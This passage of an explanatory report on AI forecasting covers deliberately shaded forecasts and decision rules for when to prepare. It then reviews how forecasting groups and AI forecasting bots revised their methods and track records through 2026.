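Gneiting quotes a warning from Engelberg, Manski and Williams that when people are simply asked to "predict" something, some may report their average, others their median, and others a cautious figure that allows for the consequences of being wrong. Readers often can't tell which one they have been given.

Suppose the forecaster worries that nobody will act on a median of 2036, so she publishes January 2032 instead and moves all her other dates earlier in proportion. The agency doesn't know this and applies its own rule, so it counts caution twice and gets September 2028 instead of January 2030. In this example the mistake only raises the average cost from $9.6 million to about $10 million, because the agency doesn't lose much by being early.

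Other readers lose more from the shaded forecast. Suppose a health ministry is deciding when to stop training radiologists, and each year too soon costs it $9 million while each year too late costs $1 million. Its best date is the 90th percentile of the honest forecast, January 2052. With the shaded forecast it would stop in late 2040, and its average cost would rise by about 60%. No single amount of caution suits both readers, so the forecaster should publish her honest distribution and let each reader apply its own costs. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) makes the general point that the forecast is the whole distribution, and that picking one number from it is a decision that depends on what errors cost.

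Officials may ignore a 10% chance but act on a date, so an exaggerated forecast might lead to better preparation than an honest one. But if a forecaster presents her 10th-percentile date as her forecast, that date will pass without the event nine times out of ten, even if she is perfectly calibrated. Her readers will count those misses as overestimates and start discounting everything she publishes. Someone who corrects forecasts for past errors would then push her next date later, which would undo the caution and could also distort her honest forecasts.

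### When a one-sided record is deliberate

Evidence from economics fits Croushore's point that forecasters may be biased on purpose. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) studied 108 professional forecasters of US output growth, each with at least 20 quarters of forecasts. Of these, 90 forecast too little growth on average. A standard test, which assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad, rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters. When the test allowed errors in one direction to be worse, the figure fell to about 5%, the share expected by chance alone. Forecasters only had to treat predicting too much growth as modestly worse than predicting too little. Elliott and colleagues caution that tests on such short records often miss real irrationality.

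*Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, an earlier working paper by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), shows how to infer a forecaster's costs from her record. It starts from the same rule the agency uses. If she chooses the best number given her costs, the share of outcomes that fall below her forecasts should equal the cost of forecasting too low divided by the sum of the costs of forecasting too low and too high. So if 30% of outcomes fall below her forecasts, she is acting as though forecasting too high costs about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as forecasting too low. The paper then tests whether information she already had could have predicted her errors in ways these costs don't explain. If it could, she was also making mistakes.

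Deliberate caution is a less likely explanation for the misses in the 2022 persuasion tournament, because the tournament paid people for accuracy. Whatever the reason a forecast was shaded, a reader has to correct for the shading before applying a rule for when to prepare.

### Who should decide how cautious to be?

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) argue in *False Dichotomy Alert* that analysts should supply the most accurate probabilities they can, and policymakers should decide how high a probability has to be before they sound the alarm. They were answering Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who care most about warning people of rare disasters and had dismissed forecasting tournaments as a "masquerade".

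Tetlock and colleagues use *signal detection theory*, which compares how many real threats a person catches with how many false alarms they raise. In their hypothetical example, based on earlier tournament results, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must also raise the alarm in 50% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters must do so in 67%. Either group can catch more threats by lowering its threshold for raising the alarm, but will also raise more false alarms. Only better forecasting reduces false alarms without missing more threats. Raising every AI forecast out of caution is like lowering the threshold, because it doesn't help anyone tell which forecasts are too low and which are too high.

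They concede that tournament methods may help less as events get rarer, and nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. This matters for the readiness rule, which relies on the early end of the distribution. But they also argue that people who recommend precaution without stating probabilities are still using them implicitly, since they have to decide which disasters are too unlikely to prepare for.

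In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems still need a lot of human help and can't be relied on. If it continues at its recent pace, they do many month-long professional tasks with only high-level direction. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, report little expert agreement on which is most likely, and recommend no policies. This makes it hard to mistake one scenario for the forecast, but each government has to supply its own probabilities before it can choose a date.

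In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20% and superforecasters at 8%. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss from such rapid progress, it is worth taking at the experts' estimate if it costs less than a fifth of that loss, and at the superforecasters' estimate if it costs less than about a twelfth. The two estimates therefore lead to different decisions only when the precaution costs between about a twelfth and a fifth of the loss.

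The same review extends the older trend, in which the 80% time horizon doubles every seven months. That rate now looks too slow, which is a good reason to update the trend but not to change an estimate of how bad it would be to be unprepared.

Some forecasters separate how likely early arrival is from how much to prepare for it. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. He still called that chance "very concerning" and thought society was "massively underpreparing", partly because he considered such systems more likely than not within ten years. By the readiness rule, a 6% chance justifies being ready by early 2027 if a year of being unready is at least 16 times as bad as a year of being ready too early. Someone could accept his probability but reject that ratio, or the reverse.

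AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also tried to separate the two, with less success. It wrote in early 2026 that AGI "might be built soon, and thus we should be prepared", and that it had never been confident of any particular year. Several newspapers had nevertheless reported that it expected AGI in 2027 and was now backing away. Some had compared the old *most likely* year with a new *median*, which makes a change of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's forecast look like three and a half. The group has since added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Labelling a date clearly helps, but others may still report it without the label.

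### The costs of preparing early

The strongest practical objection to the readiness rule is that *E* may be much larger than people assume. Tetlock and colleagues want much more planning for disasters but warn that serious planning gets "very expensive very fast", so governments can't prepare fully for every threat. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": waiting for proof leaves people exposed, but acting too early can lock in measures that don't work. Safeguards designed for 2027's systems may be useless against those of 2032, and the agency would then have to pay for new ones.

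The value of *E*, the cost of being ready a year early, can matter more than the bias correction. If *E* is $5 million instead of $1 million, the best percentile in the example rises from the 10th to about the 36th, and the date moves from January 2030 to early 2033. A written emergency plan might cost a hundredth as much as the harm it prevents, which would put its date in early 2028. A government should apply the rule to each measure separately instead of choosing one date for "being ready for AI".

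The rule also assumes that losses build up year by year, but some might come all at once, for example if the first week of attacks does most of the damage. In that case, the agency should be ready as soon as the chance of arrival in the coming year, given that it hasn't happened yet, exceeds *E* divided by the one-off loss. With a loss of $50 million and *E* at $1 million, the threshold is 2% a year. In the invented forecast, the chance jumps from zero to about 5% a year in January 2028, so the agency should be ready by then, two years earlier than before.

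### Forecasts that change what happens

So far the arrival date hasn't depended on the forecast, but companies and governments act on forecasts. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt read as implying perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company plans around its own target dates, including automated AI research by March 2028, but admitted that they might be quite wrong. Greenblatt found it unclear to what extent that date was a prediction rather than an ambitious goal.

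A forecast can help bring about the date it predicts by attracting staff and money. It can also delay arrival if it persuades a government to impose rules or a company to pause. Either way, the forecast partly causes the error that people later measure. Suppose a forecaster warns that a system will arrive in 2030, regulators respond, and it arrives in 2033. Her forecast will look three years too early, and someone who moved her next forecast three years later would be treating the success of her warning as a bias.

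Another reason not to move a forecast earlier out of caution is that rival companies may take the earlier date as news that the goal is close and hurry, leaving less time for the preparation the forecaster wanted to encourage. A ministry that announces it will be ready by 2030 runs less of that risk, because it isn't claiming that AI will arrive by then.

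## How have forecasting groups changed their methods?

None of the main forecasting groups appears to raise its AI forecasts by a measured amount to make up for past underestimates. Since 2022, the groups have updated more often, relied more on measured trends and written more questions that they can score, and some now compare forecasters by their track records. Few groups give past misses as the reason for these changes.

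### The Forecasting Research Institute

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025 and will run until 2028. It has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as mapping what these groups believe about AI and why, so panelists explain their numerical forecasts in writing.

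In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey, nine months earlier. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
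|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, a changing mix of respondents can't explain the increases, as it might in the AI Impacts surveys. Although the average ratings rose, individuals moved in both directions. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. That doesn't look like a group correcting for a bias they all recognise. The institute didn't link the changes to past misses, and nobody can score the ratings until 2040.

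When the Forecasting Research Institute said that its median expert was underestimating progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, it pointed out that experts and superforecasters had made the same error in the 2022 tournament. The institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics, but it did not propose raising the panel's forecasts.

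After a run of underestimates, the most accurate panelists will tend to be those who gave the highest forecasts, whether through skill or because they always forecast high. Giving them more weight under this plan would therefore raise the forecasts indirectly, even if those panelists were not more skilled. To tell skill from habit, the institute needs to include questions on which progress fell short of expectations.

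*What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to use the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over a year or two also do well over five to eight years.

A newer change is to ask for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June. The median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress.

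Separate forecasts let a reader correct the speed of progress without touching the rest. Suppose she first gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, then decides that she has been too cautious and moves to 50% each. If she treats the medians as averages, her estimate of cybercrime losses rises from $52 billion to $58 billion, and her estimate of the catastrophe risk rises from 4% to 6%. The same correction adds 12% to one forecast and 50% to the other. (She would still have to trust the panel's forecasts for each case, and only the forecasts for the case that happens can ever be scored.)

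### A dispute over wording

In the panel's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. She should then predict that 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%, of panelists will choose "rapid". Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. But many panelists may have misread the question and given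 their own probability, as one superforecaster admitted doing. So the 23% could mean a 4% chance of rapid progress, a 23% chance or something else.

The institute corrected the report's wording in November 2025 but defended the question. Its researchers want to score every forecast they can, and a vote by the panel gives them an outcome to score against, since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy, one of the panel's researchers, answered that the question was never meant to cover extreme possibilities and that other questions in the survey did that better.

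This matters for bias correction because nobody can measure a forecast's error without knowing which question the forecaster answered. The 2026 question about AGI is clearer because the answer is the *probability* that most panelists will agree.

A drawback of precise wording is that it can exclude closely related events. In the 2026 survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

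### The AI Futures Project

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates earlier and listed its reasons. It had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three new models. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The group said that month that it was tentatively planning to update its forecasts every quarter, and it published updates in August and November.

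Most of the shift comes from correcting the growth rate, which would also have fixed the solar forecasts. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, a three-year horizon is about 12 doublings from the 1.5-hour horizon on METR's list that April. Those doublings take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. Kokotajlo's actual dates are earlier because his model assumes that growth will speed up. The group said that progress in coding had been faster than it expected, but it responded by re-estimating the trend, not by adding its past error.

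In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of estimating when it will arrive. One extends the growth in AI companies' revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they trust most, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

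months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The evidence for today's uplift ranges widely, from METR's study of programmers, which he reads as 1.04 to 1.2, to a survey at Anthropic, where employees' estimates averaged 4. The table applies his other two numbers to different starting points:

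| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to go | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

This method therefore depends on a number that people judge badly, as METR's trial of coding tools showed. The growth rate is more reliable, because if Anthropic's employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct.

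Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement should add only a little confidence. He guessed the inputs to each method himself, and the group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. All three methods also rely on data about the same few companies' models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

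The forecasters then adjust the model's output by hand, mostly towards later dates. Lifland does so partly because the group's previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he preferred 2030, which he still thought in August was closer to the truth. Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%, because the model seemed overconfident. Both were allowing for mistakes they hadn't found yet. By November they expected an even more advanced system, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If that proves right, their August adjustments went in the wrong direction.

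The group was surprised despite updating its forecasts often. In August it wrote that they had barely changed, but twelve weeks later it moved them by a year or more in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi argues that people should have made many of these changes months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He also worries that some forecasters are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

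### AI Digest and METR

AI Digest's survey collects forecasts once a year and scores them when the year ends. This makes it slow to reflect news, but forecasters can't quietly replace a forecast before its outcome is known, as they can when forecasts are revised often. The 2026 edition also includes a question about how much AI tools speed up research, one of the quantities that *AI 2027* got most wrong.

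METR mainly publishes measurements, which many other groups use in their forecasts. Its main changes in 2026 were revising its tasks, in January and November, and studying AI progress from inside a company. According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up there from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Naam wants forecasters to go further and base their forecasts on records of real work inside AI companies. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day, because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He credits METR with trying to fix this. His proposal would probably lead to later dates in forecasts of ordinary work, even though METR's own series has often exceeded forecasts.

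### Metaculus and AI forecasters

Besides mentioning past misses in some of its questions, Metaculus now uses AI systems as forecasters and keeps score. Since 2024 it has compared a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of its strongest human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the Pros, where 0 means that the two teams did equally well:

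| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots.

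Weighting by track record makes a large difference among bots. The ten best scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 together scored −12.08. This somewhat supports the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to find its best panelists, although bots probably differ in quality much more than experts do.

Metaculus has also tested a numerical correction on its bots, using the log-odds formula, and it improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The bots' questions cover many subjects and resolve within months, so Metaculus had a much better record to learn from than anyone has on long-range AI forecasts. The correction is for general miscalibration, not for forecasts of AI progress in particular.

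Developers can go further with bots than with people by giving a bot only the information available before a past event, changing its instructions and seeing whether its forecast improves. But the test is worthless if the underlying model learned the outcome in training, which is why Metaculus distrusts many claims that bots match the best humans.

Good scores on general questions don't show whether bots underestimate AI progress. Astral Codex Ten, describing talks with the institute's staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Many useful questions about AI are conditional. Metaculus now offers a tool, Autocast, that will forecast almost anything, including kinds of questions on which no forecaster has a record. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*,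 the commentator Hanania describes a livestream in which he and a Metaculus director asked about the probability that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how others interpret them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's forecasts for when AI would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

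Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) uses the panelists' written reasons to dispute that word. Many who expected AI to win early thought the win would mean little. The superforecasters' score came from a single round in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, many of them about weather, sport and financial data. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one might beat the score by luck. A reader who saw only the predicted dates could think these forecasters were optimistic about AI and wrongly adjust the panelists' other forecasts downward.

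In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Parity is short of a clear win, but it suggests that even the superforecasters' date may prove too late. The institute had made a better forecast in October 2025 by extending a simple trend line through the AI systems' past scores, which gave parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

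Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim that AI systems now match human forecasters, because the systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that its own statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that require a range instead of a single probability.

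### Does anyone correct for past underestimates?

The AI Futures Project has come closest to a numerical correction for past errors in AI forecasts. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo described grading *AI 2027* as an additional way of forecasting. By August they had put its pace multiplier at about 0.75, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier to account for this. But the scenario had been too fast, so the correction made its dates later. It pulled his forecast earlier only because the corrected dates were still earlier than his model's.

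| Change | Who has made it | Did they link it to past misses? |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent updating | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Futures Project | Mostly to new evidence |
| Trend baselines | AI Futures Project, using METR's data | Partly, since coding progress had beaten its expectations |
| Better questions | Forecasting Research Institute, AI Digest | The institute's rewording followed criticism, not a miss |
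| Weighting by record | Planned by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested on bots by Metaculus | The institute did |
| Numerical correction | AI Futures Project for its scenario, Metaculus for its bots | Yes, but neither corrects for underestimating AI progress |

Few groups explain why they don't raise their forecasts to correct for past underestimates. Cotra gives the clearest reason. She objects to raising forecasts mechanically because her resolved questions were easier for AI than her unresolved ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has a different reason, which follows from its aim of recording what people believe. If it raised its panel's median, the result would no longer be the panel's view. Readers can still make the correction themselves, and they will soon have better data for it, because the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 come due together, including any that were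 too high.
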